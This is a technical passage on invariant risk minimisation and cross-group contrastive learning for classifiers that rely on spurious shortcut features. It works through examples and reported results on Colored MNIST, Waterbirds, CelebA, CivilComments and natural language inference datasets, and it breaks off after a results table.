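In the two-domain example, the cue is right 75% of the time in both A and B, and the token 90% of the time in A and 80% in B. Consider a classifier that uses one of these features with weight s, so that its logit is s when the feature is positive and −s when it is negative. If the feature agrees with the label at rate p in some domain, the loss there is

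−p·ln sigmoid(s) − (1 − p)·ln(1 − sigmoid(s)),

and the derivative in the penalty is s·(sigmoid(s) − p).

For the cue, the loss is lowest when sigmoid(s) = 0.75, or s ≈ 1.10, and the derivative is zero in both domains. For the token, the pooled loss is lowest when sigmoid(s) = 0.85, or s ≈ 1.73. The derivative is then about −0.087 in A, where the classifier is underconfident, and +0.087 in B, where it is overconfident.

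| Summed over A and B | Cue | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.125 | 0.845 |
| Squared derivatives | 0 | 0.0150 |

The token has the lower loss by 0.279, but it incurs a penalty of 0.0150·λ. The cue therefore wins once λ exceeds 0.279/0.0150, or about 19. (Reducing the token's weight slightly to save on the penalty raises this threshold only to about 19.5.)

A classifier that can use both features needs a heavier penalty. The ERM solution gives the cue a weight of 1.10 and the token 1.73. Its total loss is only 0.709 and its derivatives are smaller, at about ±0.058, so it scores better than the cue alone until λ reaches about 62. For any finite λ, the best classifier with both features keeps some weight on the token, because a small weight reduces the loss in proportion to its size but adds to the penalty only in proportion to its square.

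### Results on Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST has the same agreement rates as the two-domain example, with the digit's shape as the genuine cue and its colour as the shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on it and averaged the results over ten runs. IRMv1 scored 70.8% on the training domains. On the test domain it scored 66.9%, compared with 17.1% for ERM and 73.0% for the greyscale network. A classifier that ignores colour can score at most 75% because of the flipped labels.

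IRMv1 had an advantage in this comparison. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for IRMv1 using accuracy on both the training and test domains, but chose those for ERM arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with squared error and 100 random settings for each method, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But the IRMv1 model with the lowest training objective, which someone without test data would have to choose, did notably worse on the test domain than a model that always outputs zero.

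The experiment also does not show whether IRM works better than class-conditional matching. Arjovsky and colleagues note that matching the representation within each class could in principle solve Colored MNIST equally well, because the proportions of digits and labels are the same in every domain. IRM would have an advantage if the proportions of digits differed between domains.

### How many training domains are needed

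Two training domains are enough to show that a single shortcut's reliability varies, but a combination of shortcuts may look stable even though each one varies. Suppose two unstable features have independent noise of variance 1. For positive texts, their means are 2 and 1 in domain A and 1 and 2 in domain B, and for negative texts the signs are flipped. The sum of the two features has a mean of 3 for positive texts in both domains. A classifier that uses the sum therefore has the same best weight in A and B and satisfies the IRM constraint, but it fails in any domain where both features' links to the label are reversed. A third training domain with means 2 and 2 would rule this classifier out, because the sum's mean there is 4 and the best weight is different.

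*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) derives an exact threshold for the number of training domains IRM needs to exclude unstable features. In its model, a label generates stable features, whose distribution given the label is the same in every domain, and k unstable features, whose centres and variances depend on the domain. The input is a linear mixture of all these features. Making a combination of unstable features look stable imposes one linear equation per training domain, and the combination has k adjustable weights. With k domains or fewer, and linearly independent centres, a solution exists. The resulting predictor satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower training loss than the best predictor that uses only stable features, so IRM selects it over that predictor. With more than k domains, apart from degenerate cases, every linear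 representation that satisfies the constraint excludes the unstable features.

The failure can be severe. If the apparently stable combination predicts the label better than the stable features do, a predictor that uses no stable features can satisfy the constraint and have a lower error in the training domains.

Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved that, in the linear case, about n − r + n/r sufficiently different training domains are enough to guarantee that an invariance found in training holds in all domains. Here n is the number of input dimensions and r is the rank of the representation, which is the number of independent input directions it keeps. For 100 input dimensions and a representation that keeps 10 stable ones, this is about 100 domains. The threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues is 91, which is hardly more practical.

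These counts overstate the number of domains needed if the unstable features vary together. Suppose every shortcut is weaker in B than in A by the same factor, with equal noise. Every combination of shortcuts that predicts the label then also weakens by that factor, so two domains are enough for any number of shortcuts. This may explain IRM's success in a synthetic regression experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, which had ten unstable features and three training domains. A single parameter controlled how the domains differed, and IRM recovered the true weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight versions of the task.

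For non-linear encoders, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that adding training domains does not help in the same way. They construct a predictor that uses only stable features when the unstable ones lie within a set radius of some training domain's centre, and behaves like ERM everywhere else. In high dimensions, almost all the training data lie within that radius. With 100 unstable features and one choice of radius, at most about four training examples in a million fall outside it. The IRMv1 penalty is then almost zero, but in a sufficiently distant domain nearly every input falls outside, and the predictor is as unreliable as ERM. If the relationship between the unstable features and the label is reversed strongly enough, the predictor can be wrong on more than 97% of inputs.

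This theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores well on the training objective, but not that gradient descent finds it. A rule with so many special regions may be hard to learn. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on training domains that barely overlap, so the encoder can in effect memorise them. The theorem still rules out a general guarantee for new domains based only on a small training penalty.

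### How IRMv1 differs from true IRM

The IRM constraint compares w with every possible classifier, whereas IRMv1 compares it only with rescaled versions of itself. Kamath and colleagues studied this difference in a family of problems that includes the two-domain example. With the example's rates and squared error, both versions select only the cue. But the result changes if the cue is right 90% of the time in both domains and the token is right 80% of the time in one domain and 75% in the other.

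The table describes three predictors for this case. Labels are −1 or +1, and each output is measured in the direction of the cue. The last column gives half the mean squared error in a new domain where the token is right only 10% of the time.

| Predictor | Output when cue and token agree | Output when they disagree | Loss in the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| True IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
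| IRMv1 as λ grows without limit | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 depends on the token even more than ERM does. Its output is slightly too confident when the features agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These errors cancel exactly in both training domains, so rescaling the whole output would not help and the penalty is zero. True IRM excludes this predictor because an unrestricted classifier could correct each output value separately.

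Adding training domains does not solve the problem if the token is right more than 72% of the time in each, because the errors cancel there too. However, all three predictors follow the cue, so they give the same yes-or-no answers and are right 90% of the time in the new domain. The failure therefore affects their confidence, not their accuracy. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST with these rates, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1 was more clearly worse than ERM when the network processed shape and colour separately.

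True IRM can also select a poor predictor when several are invariant. In another example by Kamath and colleagues, one predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every domain, while the loss of another ranges from about 0.455 to 0.50. Both satisfy the constraint in every domain. If the second has the lower loss in the training domains, IRM selects it, even though its worst-case loss is higher.

### Sampling noise and the choice of λ

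In a finite sample, even a genuine cue does not have exactly the same reliability in every domain. Suppose its observed reliability is 74.5% in A and 75.5% in B. The derivatives s·(sigmoid(s) − 0.745) and s·(sigmoid(s) − 0.755) can both be zero only if s = 0, so the exact constraint excludes every classifier that uses the cue.

Kamath and colleagues found the same with three domains in which the cue is right 75% of the time and the token is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, respectively. When they changed these rates by at most half a percentage point, only a predictor that always outputs zero still satisfied the IRMv1 constraint exactly. With a finite λ, IRMv1 gave similar results on the original and altered rates at lower values of λ, but as λ increased, it switched abruptly to the zero predictor on the altered rates.

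The weight λ must therefore be large enough to remove the shortcut but small enough that sampling noise does not rule out the cue. With 1,000 texts per domain, an observed rate of 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the cue's observed rates are 73.6% and 76.4%, a classifier that always outputs zero beats the cue once λ exceeds about 580. In a choice between the cue, the token and a constant output, the usable range is roughly 19 to 580. This range narrows if the samples are smaller or the shortcut's reliability varies less between domains.

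The code repository *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the Colored MNIST result, documents this failure. After many trials, the reproduction came close to the published accuracy, but training was unstable across random seeds. The most common failure came from too heavy a penalty, which made the encoder give the same output for every image and left accuracy at 50%.

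Validation on held-out data from the training domains cannot identify the right λ, because a model that uses the shortcut is more accurate on that data. Kamath and colleagues write that no principled method for choosing λ is known. Another labelled domain could be used for validation, but only if the shortcut is weaker there than in the training domains.

### Why the penalty vanishes in large networks

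When a large network uses a shortcut for most examples and memorises the exceptions, the loss in each domain is close to zero, and so is the IRMv1 penalty.

If the logit for an example favours the correct class by a margin m, the derivative of that example's loss with respect to the dummy classifier is −m/(1 + exp(m)). This is −0.24 for a margin of 2, −0.0005 for a margin of 10 and practically zero for a margin of 20. So once all the margins are large, rescaling the logits hardly affects the loss in any domain, whichever features produced them.

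Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, state this as a bound. If the losses of all training domains sum to at most δ, the squared derivative in each domain is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how quickly the derivative can change with w. The bound holds because a loss cannot be negative, and if a loss near zero had a steep slope that changed only gradually, a short step would take it below zero. The penalty can therefore influence training only while the loss is substantial.

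Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that when some predictor is right on every example in every domain, fitting the training data perfectly may lead to invariance, but only with data from many domains. With only a few domains, a network can reach zero training loss through shortcuts and memorisation. In Colored MNIST a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a network can reach a low loss only by using colour, memorising images or both. A small network cannot memorise much, so the penalty has more effect.

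### A proof that IRM can be optimal

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023) prove in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, under certain conditions, solving the two-level problem minimises the worst-case loss over all domains. They divide the input into a stable part X₁ and a remainder X₂. The possible domains are all distributions in which X₁ has the same relationship to the label, so X₂ may relate to the label in any way.

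The proof first shows that the best prediction from X₁ alone minimises the worst-case loss. For any domain, there is another in which X₁ and the label have the same joint distribution but X₂ is pure noise, so no predictor can gain from X₂ there. The proof then shows that a representation that is invariant across all possible domains can depend only on X₁. If its value changed with X₂, one could construct two domains in which the same value accompanied different labels. IRM therefore searches only among functions of X₁ and finds the best one.

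For classification, the theorem requires continuous encoders and classifiers and the following conditions:

- Every representation that is invariant across the training domains is also invariant across all possible domains.
- The training domains together cover every possible value of X₁.
- The representation has more dimensions than X₁.
- X₁ never determines the label with certainty.

The theorem requires that invariances in the training domains hold in every domain, which excludes by assumption the problem that Rosenfeld and colleagues identified. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that nobody has yet found which training domains meet this requirement in their general setting. The last condition excludes tasks in which the genuine features determine the label. The theorem also assumes that the two-level problem is solved exactly and does not cover IRMv1, so it supports the principle behind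 IRM more than the algorithm that researchers use.

### Two modified penalties from 2025

Yoshida and Slavakis try to make the penalty more sensitive to small differences between training domains. They square the derivative for each example before averaging, whereas IRMv1 averages first. The new penalty J_d is therefore linear in the domain's data distribution, so its value for a mixture of domains is the weighted sum of their individual values. They also allow negative weights, which extrapolates to domains more extreme than any in the training data. One version uses the largest extrapolated value as the penalty. With two domains and a minimum weight of −1, this is twice the larger J_d, minus the smaller. The other version uses the sum of the J_d values plus their variance across domains.

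In the two-domain example, J_d for the cue is 0.23 in both domains, while J_d for the token is 0.28 in A and 0.49 in B. Both versions therefore favour the cue. But J_d is not zero for a genuine feature with noisy labels, so a heavy penalty also makes correct predictions less confident. J_d also has the same problem with large networks, because the derivative for each example still vanishes when the network fits every example.

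Yoshida and Slavakis tested IRMv1 and the worst-case version on a regression problem with two training domains, and measured the mean squared error in the weights on the genuine features. A model that ignored these features would have an error of 1. When the domains differed moderately, the error was 0.80 for IRMv1 and 0.22 for the worst-case version. When the domains were more alike, the errors rose to 1.42 and 1.01, so neither method was better than ignoring the genuine features. The worst-case version needed less difference between the domains than IRMv1 did, but it still needed some.

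They also trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on four datasets. Colored FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing with a planted colour shortcut. The domains in PACS and VLCS differ in visual style or source, and neither dataset has a planted shortcut.

| Test accuracy | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
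| Variance version | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% |
| Worst-case version | 66.8% | 73.5% | 72.7% | 59.0% |

The variance version improved on IRMv1 by up to 3.4 points. But almost all of the advantage over ERM came from the two datasets with planted colours, which were built to match IRM's assumption. On PACS every version of IRM did worse than ERM, and on VLCS the gains were at most 1.3 points. A small penalty was not a reliable sign of invariance, because on Colored MNIST the IRMv1 penalty was close to zero during the last 50 passes through the training data even though test accuracy was lower than with the new penalties.

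Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, build on work that interprets the IRM penalty as a form of total variation. Total variation measures how much a function changes over its range of inputs, and image-processing methods use it to remove noise while keeping sharp edges. The penalty averages the size of the derivative over classifiers and then squares the average. Wang and colleagues make λ depend on the encoder through a second set of parameters, which training adjusts to increase the penalty while the encoder learns to reduce the total objective. They report that the method outperforms the earlier total-variation version of IRM in most situations.

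Since the penalty is never negative, the second set of parameters can increase it only by making λ as large as the model allows, so someone must still choose that limit. Wang and colleagues also prove that their algorithm converges if the k-th step has length 1/kᵖ with p > 1. These lengths have a finite sum, so the encoder's parameters can move only a limited distance from their starting point, however long training continues. For p = 2, that distance is at most about 1.64. The parameters therefore converge, but the proof does not show that they converge to an invariant predictor.

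## Contrastive losses across groups: pulling together same-class examples that differ otherwise

A contrastive loss trains an encoder to pull the representations of some pairs of examples together and push those of other pairs apart. A cross-group contrastive loss takes its same-class pairs from different groups, so that the two examples share their class and as little else as possible.

The method assumes that every class contains enough examples where the shortcut fails. Unlike IRM, it does not need the shortcut's reliability to vary between domains. If the token in the two-domain example predicted the label correctly 90% of the time in both A and B, it would still be wrong for a tenth of the texts in each class, and these could be paired with the rest.

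### The supervised contrastive loss

Most of these methods build on a loss introduced for image classification by Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*. Each example i in a training batch takes a turn as the anchor. The other examples in the batch are positives if they have the anchor's class and negatives if they do not. The representations z are scaled to length 1, so the product zᵢ·zⱼ is a similarity between −1 and 1. The loss for the anchor is

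Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_p ln[ exp(zᵢ·z_p/τ) / Σ_a exp(zᵢ·z_a/τ) ],

where p runs over the set of positives P(i), and a runs over every example in the batch except the anchor.

The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar examples. Suppose an anchor has one positive with similarity 0.5 and two negatives with similarities 0.8 and 0. At τ = 1, the negatives account for 46% and 21% of the denominator, and each is pushed away in proportion to its share. At τ = 0.1, the closer negative accounts for 95% and the other for almost nothing. A low temperature therefore focuses training on hard negatives, the ones the encoder currently confuses with the anchor.

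With one positive and one negative, the loss reduces to ln(1 + exp((s⁻ − s⁺)/τ)), where s⁺ and s⁻ are their similarities to the anchor. This is similar to the older triplet loss, which requires the positive to be closer to the anchor than the negative by a fixed margin, but it is smooth. Triplet losses usually need a separate search for hard negatives, whereas this loss can get many from a large batch.

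*Tuned Contrastive Learning* (2023) points out that the formula's denominator includes all the positives, so they compete with one another as if they were negatives. Even if ten positives coincide with the anchor and every negative is far away, each fraction is 1/10, so the loss cannot fall below ln 10 ≈ 2.3. The influence of a hard negative also weakens as the batch and the number of positives grow.

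### Pairing across domains or across the shortcut

Researchers use "cross-group" for two designs, one that pairs same-class examples from different domains and one that pairs same-class examples with different values of the shortcut. The two-domain example shows how much the choice between them matters.

| How pairs are chosen | Same-class pairs sharing the token value | Different-class pairs sharing it |
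|---|---|---|
| At random from the pooled data | 74.5% | 25.5% |
| From different domains | 74% | 26% |
| Same class with different token values, different class with the same value | 0% | 100% |

Under all three designs, the genuine cue has the same value in 62.5% of same-class pairs and 37.5% of different-class pairs. With pairs from different domains, the token is still better than the cue for grouping examples of the same class, so keeping it lowers the loss. With pairs chosen by token value, every positive has a different token from the anchor and every negative shares the anchor's token, so the encoder can lower the loss only by dropping the token and using the cue.

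If a feature agrees with the label at rates a and b in two domains with balanced classes, a cross-domain pair from the same class shares its value at the rate ½ + 2(a − ½)(b − ½). This rate is above one half whenever the feature correlates with the label in the same direction in both domains. Pairing across domains therefore discourages a shortcut only if its correlation with the label reverses between training domains, as when "long" is a complaint about the wait in restaurant reviews and praise for battery life in laptop reviews. Pairing also removes features that mark the domain, such as the style of an image, because two examples from different domains never share them.

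Pairing examples across values of the shortcut has no such restriction, but it requires knowing or inferring what the shortcut is. When the shortcut is known, researchers can choose the pairs precisely. *SpurCon* (2026), a method for medical images, gives the highest weight to pairs that differ only in the shortcut, a lower weight to pairs that match in every attribute, and the lowest to pairs that match only in class.

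### Correct-N-Contrast

Correct-N-Contrast (CNC), from Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, infers the shortcut from the behaviour of an ordinary classifier. If ERM learns to rely on a shortcut, its predictions reveal the shortcut's value. The method has two stages:

1. Train a classifier by ERM, with strong regularisation or for only a few passes through the data so that it does not memorise the exceptions, and record its prediction for every training example.
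2. Train a new model. For each anchor, choose positives with the same class but a different recorded prediction, and negatives with a different class but the same prediction. Minimise λ times the contrastive loss plus (1 − λ) times the ordinary cross-entropy.

Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.75 in their experiments. For the main results, they grouped the first model's representations into as many clusters as there are classes and used these clusters instead of the model's predictions, because the clusters matched the shortcut more closely.

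This procedure suits the two-domain example well and needs no domain labels. The ERM classifier predicts the token's value for every text. The procedure then pairs an anchor whose token matches its class with misclassified texts of the same class, and contrasts the anchor with misclassified texts of the other class.

The procedure fails if ERM relies mainly on the genuine feature, because the first model's predictions show which feature it uses but not whether that feature is reliable. In the example by Kamath and colleagues where the cue is right 90% of the time and the token 80% and 75%, ERM relies on the cue. CNC would then pair same-class texts with different cue values and contrast different-class texts with the same cue value, which would train the encoder to discard the cue. The encoder would keep the token, because about 65% of same-class pairs share it, against 35% of different-class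 pairs.

### A bound on the worst-group gap

Zhang and colleagues justify the method with a bound on the gap between the worst group and the average within a class y. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L_worst(y) − L_avg(y) ≤ B·C₁·D(y) + C₂·√(8 ln(k/δ)/n).

D(y) is the alignment loss, the average distance between the representations of the two groups in the class that are farthest apart. B limits the size of the final layer's weights, C₁ limits how quickly the loss changes with the classifier's output, and C₂ is the largest possible loss. The class has k groups, and the smallest has n training examples.

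Moving a representation by a distance r changes the loss by at most B·C₁·r, so two groups whose representations are close on average must have similar average losses. The class's average loss is a weighted average of its groups' losses, so the worst group's average loss can exceed it by at most the largest difference between two groups' average losses. The last term allows for sampling error.

The sampling term is large when the smallest group has few examples, which is when the method is most needed. For two groups and δ = 0.05, a smallest group of 100 examples gives a term of 0.54·C₂, more than half the largest possible loss. Reducing it to 0.1·C₂ takes about 3,000 examples in that group. The bound also limits only the gap, not the loss itself. An encoder that gives every input the same representation has perfect alignment but cannot tell the classes apart. When Zhang and colleagues minimised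 the distance directly instead of using the contrastive loss, alignment improved but the representations carried less information about the class, because nothing pushed the classes apart.

Theory and practice also differ because the contrastive loss compares representations scaled to length 1, while the classifier receives them unscaled. The representations of two groups can therefore point in the same direction, which satisfies the contrastive loss, and still be far apart by the distance used in the bound.

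### Results on images and on CivilComments

Zhang and colleagues tested CNC on three image datasets and one text dataset. In Waterbirds, 95% of the birds appear against the background typical of their class. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 6% of the blond people are men. In CivilComments, a model could use mentions of the eight demographic identities as shortcuts. They compared CNC with methods including Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains by ERM and then trains again with extra copies of the examples the first model misclassified, and group DRO, which uses true group labels to minimise the loss on the group where it is highest.

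| Worst-group / average accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6% / 97.3% | 47.7% / 94.9% | 58.6% / 92.1% |
| JTT | 83.8% / 89.3% | 81.5% / 88.1% | 69.3% / 91.1% |
| CNC | 88.5% / 90.9% | 88.8% / 89.9% | 68.9% / 81.7% |
| Group DRO | 89.9% / 92.0% | 88.9% / 93.9% | 69.8% / 89.0% |

On images, CNC nearly matched group DRO without using group labels in training. On a version of Colored MNIST where 99.5% of the training digits have the colour associated with their class, CNC reached 77.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 0% for ERM and 74.5% for JTT.

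On CivilComments, CNC raised worst-group accuracy by about ten points over ERM but lowered average accuracy by about ten. JTT reached the same worst-group accuracy and lost one point of average accuracy, so the contrastive loss had no advantage over repeating the misclassified comments. Zhang and colleagues say they ran this experiment only once because they lacked time and computing power, although they also report a spread of 2.1 points for the result.

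The inferred groups probably fit this dataset poorly. The first model predicts one of two values, while a comment can mention any of eight identities or several at once, so two comments with different predictions may well mention the same identity. The link between identity and label is also weaker than in Waterbirds. The share of toxic comments ranges from 9% for those that mention Christians to 31% for those that mention Black people. The first model is therefore likely to make many of its mistakes on comments that are difficult for other reasons.

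In further tests on Waterbirds, the choice of pairs mattered more than the contrastive loss itself. When Zhang and colleagues chose positives and negatives by class alone, as Khosla and colleagues do, worst-group accuracy was 62.3%, no better than ERM. When they restored their rule for positives but still took negatives from any other class, it rose to 82.2%.

They also tried domain-adversarial training, with the inferred shortcut as the domain (the background in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA). Worst-group accuracy fell to 37.4% on Waterbirds and 28.1% on CelebA, well below ERM. The limit for unequal class rates predicts this kind of failure. If waterbirds make up 95% of the birds in one domain and 5% in the other, exact matching forces the error rates in the two domains to sum to at least 90 percentage points. Contrastive pairs avoid this problem because they align groups only within a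 class.

### Pairing across domains in practice

In *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) pair same-class images from different domains. Their main tests of this pairing use OfficeHome, which has 65 object classes in four domains that differ in visual style. In each test, they train on three domains and evaluate on the fourth.

| Added to a baseline on OfficeHome | Mean accuracy on the unseen domain |
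|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.6% |
| Pairs of altered copies of the same image | 68.9% |
| Same-class pairs within a domain | 70.4% |
| Same-class pairs from any domain | 71.8% |
| Same-class pairs from different domains only | 71.9% |

Pairs from different domains help here because style indicates the domain but little about the object. But requiring the pairs to come from different domains gained only 0.1 points over pooling the domains. The final system reached 73.5%, and removing both the cross-domain pairs and the stronger image alterations that accompany them lowered this only to 73.1%. Most of the gain came from keeping the representations close to those of the original pre-trained network. Wei and colleagues observed that this network already places images of the same class near one another across domains, including the unseen one, and that ordinary fine-tuning breaks these connections.

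In *Domain Generalization for Text Classification with Memory-Based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Tan, He and colleagues (2022) applied the supervised contrastive loss to batches of text from several domains. Positives are same-class texts from any domain, so they did not deliberately select cross-domain pairs. They fine-tuned the language encoder RoBERTa-large on Amazon reviews of three product types and tested it on a fourth. In a second task, they trained on tweets about four news events, labelled as rumours or not, and tested on tweets about a fifth.

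| RoBERTa-large on unseen domains | Reviews, accuracy | Rumours, micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 92.50% | 62.04% |
| With domain-adversarial training | 93.04% | 61.83% |
| With the contrastive loss | 92.69% | 61.63% |
| With the contrastive loss and a memory of 128 texts | 93.85% | 64.86% |

The plain contrastive loss made almost no difference, which Tan and colleagues attribute to the batch size of 16. An anchor in such a batch has on average 7.5 positives, about five of them from other domains. Tan and colleagues therefore added a memory bank, which stores the representations and labels of the most recent texts so that they can be reused as positives and negatives. With 128 stored texts, an anchor has about 71 positives. The memory bank raised GPU memory use from 14.1 to 14.7 gigabytes, whereas increasing the batch size to 128 would need an estimated 64 gigabytes.

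Their multilingual experiments used batches of only two texts, so the plain loss has no effect. If the other text has the same class, the fraction in the loss is exactly 1 and its logarithm is 0. If it has a different class, there is no positive. Scores with the plain loss were within 0.3 points of the baseline in each language, and these differences must be noise. With the memory bank of 128 texts, scores rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points in the cross-language tests.

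A larger memory can lower accuracy. With 256 stored texts, accuracy on the reviews fell to 93.62%, because the encoder had changed since it computed the oldest representations. The benefit was greatest when labels were scarce. With only 60 training reviews, accuracy on electronics rose from 64% to 79%, whereas on the full data it rose from 93.7% to 95.1%.

Later work on text keeps the memory bank and adds other components. *UniGen* (2024), a method for sentiment classification, trains on generated text and combines the memory bank with a second, slowly updated encoder, which makes the stored representations less out of date. *Learning to Generalize Unseen Domains via Multi-Source Meta Learning for Text Classification* (2024) adds meta-learning, in which the training procedure simulates the move to an unseen domain. Both methods are designed to learn features that hold across domains, so neither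 pairing scheme targets a shortcut that has the same correlation with the label in every training domain.

### Inferring groups without labels

CNC and JTT both depend on the first model making mistakes. A large network that fits its training data perfectly makes none, so its predictions on that data give no information beyond the class. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, avoid this problem by using clusters in the representation of a fully trained network. In CelebA, four clusters separated men from women with 96.5% purity, slightly better than they separated blond from non-blond people (95.6%), although the network had been trained only on hair-colour labels.

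Their method, PRUSC, uses eight clusters. Positives have the anchor's class but come from another cluster, while negatives come from the anchor's own cluster, whatever their class. Unlike CNC, PRUSC deliberately pushes some same-class examples apart, to break up the clusters. It also reuses the trained network instead of training a new one. It learns which half of the weights to remove, then fine-tunes the rest on a small, class-balanced subset.

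On CelebA, PRUSC raised worst-group accuracy from 49.7% to 89.7%, about the same as the 88.9% that Le and colleagues quote for CNC. On Waterbirds it reached 82.5%, against 89.9% for CNC. CNC had an advantage because it uses group labels in the validation data to choose its settings, while PRUSC uses none. The contrastive loss is only one part of PRUSC, but retraining just the final layer on the balanced subset that PRUSC uses gave only 67.7% on CelebA, so rebalancing alone does not explain the gain.

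Le and colleagues also tested a skin-cancer dataset with one group missing. Almost half of the benign images show coloured patches stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant images do. For evaluation, they added patches to some malignant images, and their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.1%, compared with 34.4% for ERM. Aligning benign images with and without patches may be enough to teach the encoder to ignore patches in both classes. The assumption that every class must contain exceptions may therefore be stricter than necessary, at least when the shortcut looks the same in each class.

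Other methods infer groups at different points in training. SPARE clusters the model's outputs during the first few passes through the data, when a strong shortcut already separates the groups. Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL) searches for the split of the data on which the ERM model most violates the IRM condition, then applies group DRO to those groups. On CivilComments, EIIL reached 67.0% worst-group accuracy and 90.5% average accuracy. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) applies a cluster-based correction to BERT and tests it on datasets including CivilComments and the sentence pairs of MultiNLI.

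All these methods can find only the shortcuts that the first model has learned, and Ravuru and Srivastava found that a model may use only some of the correlations in its data. If a second model is prevented from using one shortcut, it may learn another that the inferred groups do not reflect.

### Scarce pairs and wrong groups

In the two-domain example, the shortcut token does not match the class in 15% of the texts. In a random batch of 16, an anchor whose token matches its class has on average 15 × 0.5 × 0.15 ≈ 1.1 same-class partners with the other token value. If the token matched the class 99% of the time, the average would be 0.075, and most batches would contain no such partner for the anchor. A memory bank of 128 texts would raise the average to about 0.7.

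CNC avoids the shortage by building each batch around its anchors. For CivilComments it selected 16 positives and 16 negatives at a time. *SpurCon* also uses a sampler to place matching examples in the same batch. Neither method adds new examples that break the shortcut. If 10 texts in a class of 1,000 break it, those 10 must serve as partners for the other 990, and a large encoder may memorise them instead of learning what they share with the rest.

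Errors in the inferred groups also do more damage when few examples break the shortcut. CNC's first model identified the background correctly for 94.7% of Waterbirds images. If 5% of the images break the shortcut and the errors were spread evenly, only about half of the images that appear to break it would actually do so. The rest are ordinary same-class examples with the same background as the anchor, so they dilute the useful pairs but do not reverse their effect. CNC's worst-group accuracy was still close to the 90.1% it reached with the true backgrounds.

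The method tolerates less noise when exceptions to the shortcut are rarer. On Colored MNIST, Zhang and colleagues started from the true colours and replaced a fraction of them at random. Only about 0.5% of the digits break the shortcut, so 1% noise is enough to create more false exceptions than real ones. Worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% without noise to 76.5% at 1% noise and 61.3% at 10%. JTT fell further, from 78.4% to 70.2% at 1% noise and 53.8% at 10%.

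## Planted shortcuts in text: where invariant risk minimisation works

IRM's clearest successes on text come from experiments in which researchers plant the shortcut themselves. They can then ensure that its reliability varies between the training domains, as IRM requires. For example, they can add a word that agrees with the label in 70% of one domain's texts and 90% of the other's.

### From single letters to real sentence pairs

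In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t* (2021), Dranker, He and Belinkov compared IRMv1 with ERM on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). They ran three experiments, each with two training domains and each closer to real data than the last.

In the simplest experiment, each premise and each hypothesis was a single letter, a or b, and the premise entailed the hypothesis if the letters were the same. The researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. They then appended to each hypothesis a second letter that matched the label 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other. In the test data, the second letter was always misleading and the labels were correct. ERM scored 85.3% in training and 0% on the test, as expected of a classifier that uses only the second letter. IRM scored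 75.4% in training and 100% on the test, as expected of a classifier that compares the premise with the first letter of the hypothesis.

The next experiment used about 549,000 real sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset similar to MNLI, and a fine-tuned BERT encoder. The shortcut was an artificial token at the start of the hypothesis, with a different token for each of the three labels. The token matched the label 70% of the time in one domain and 90% in the other. Dranker and colleagues also trained a reference model on the same data without the added tokens.

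| Share of test pairs where the token is right | 80% | 33% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| ERM | 93.5% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| IRM | 92.3% | 87.2% | 83.5% |

When the token was always wrong, IRM beat ERM by 4.3 points, less than half of the 9.8-point gap between ERM and the reference model. With three other sets of tokens, IRM's gain over ERM was 4.0 to 6.2 points. ERM's performance dropped much less than in the letter experiment because the token was no longer the best predictor. The reference model was right about 90% of the time, while a classifier that followed only the token would be right on 80% of the training pairs.

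The last experiment used shortcuts that were already in the data. In SNLI, the hypothesis alone is often enough to predict the label, for example because negation is common in contradictions. In MNLI, high word overlap between the two sentences suggests entailment. Experimenters can't reassign these features at will, so Dranker and colleagues trained an auxiliary model on only the shortcut (the hypothesis without its premise, or a few measures of overlap) and sorted the pairs by its predictions. A pair was "aligned" if this model was confident and right, "misaligned" if it was confident and wrong, and "unbiased" if its prediction was close to a uniform guess. They then sampled two domains in which 70% and 90% of the pairs with a shortcut were aligned.

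| | Unbiased pairs | Aligned pairs | Misaligned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis shortcut, ERM (accuracy) | 84.5% | 97.4% | 62.6% |
| Hypothesis shortcut, IRM (accuracy) | 82.6% | 91.4% | 65.1% |
| Overlap shortcut, ERM (macro-F1) | 85.2% | 96.7% | 62.7% |
| Overlap shortcut, IRM (macro-F1) | 83.8% | 95.4% | 64.1% |

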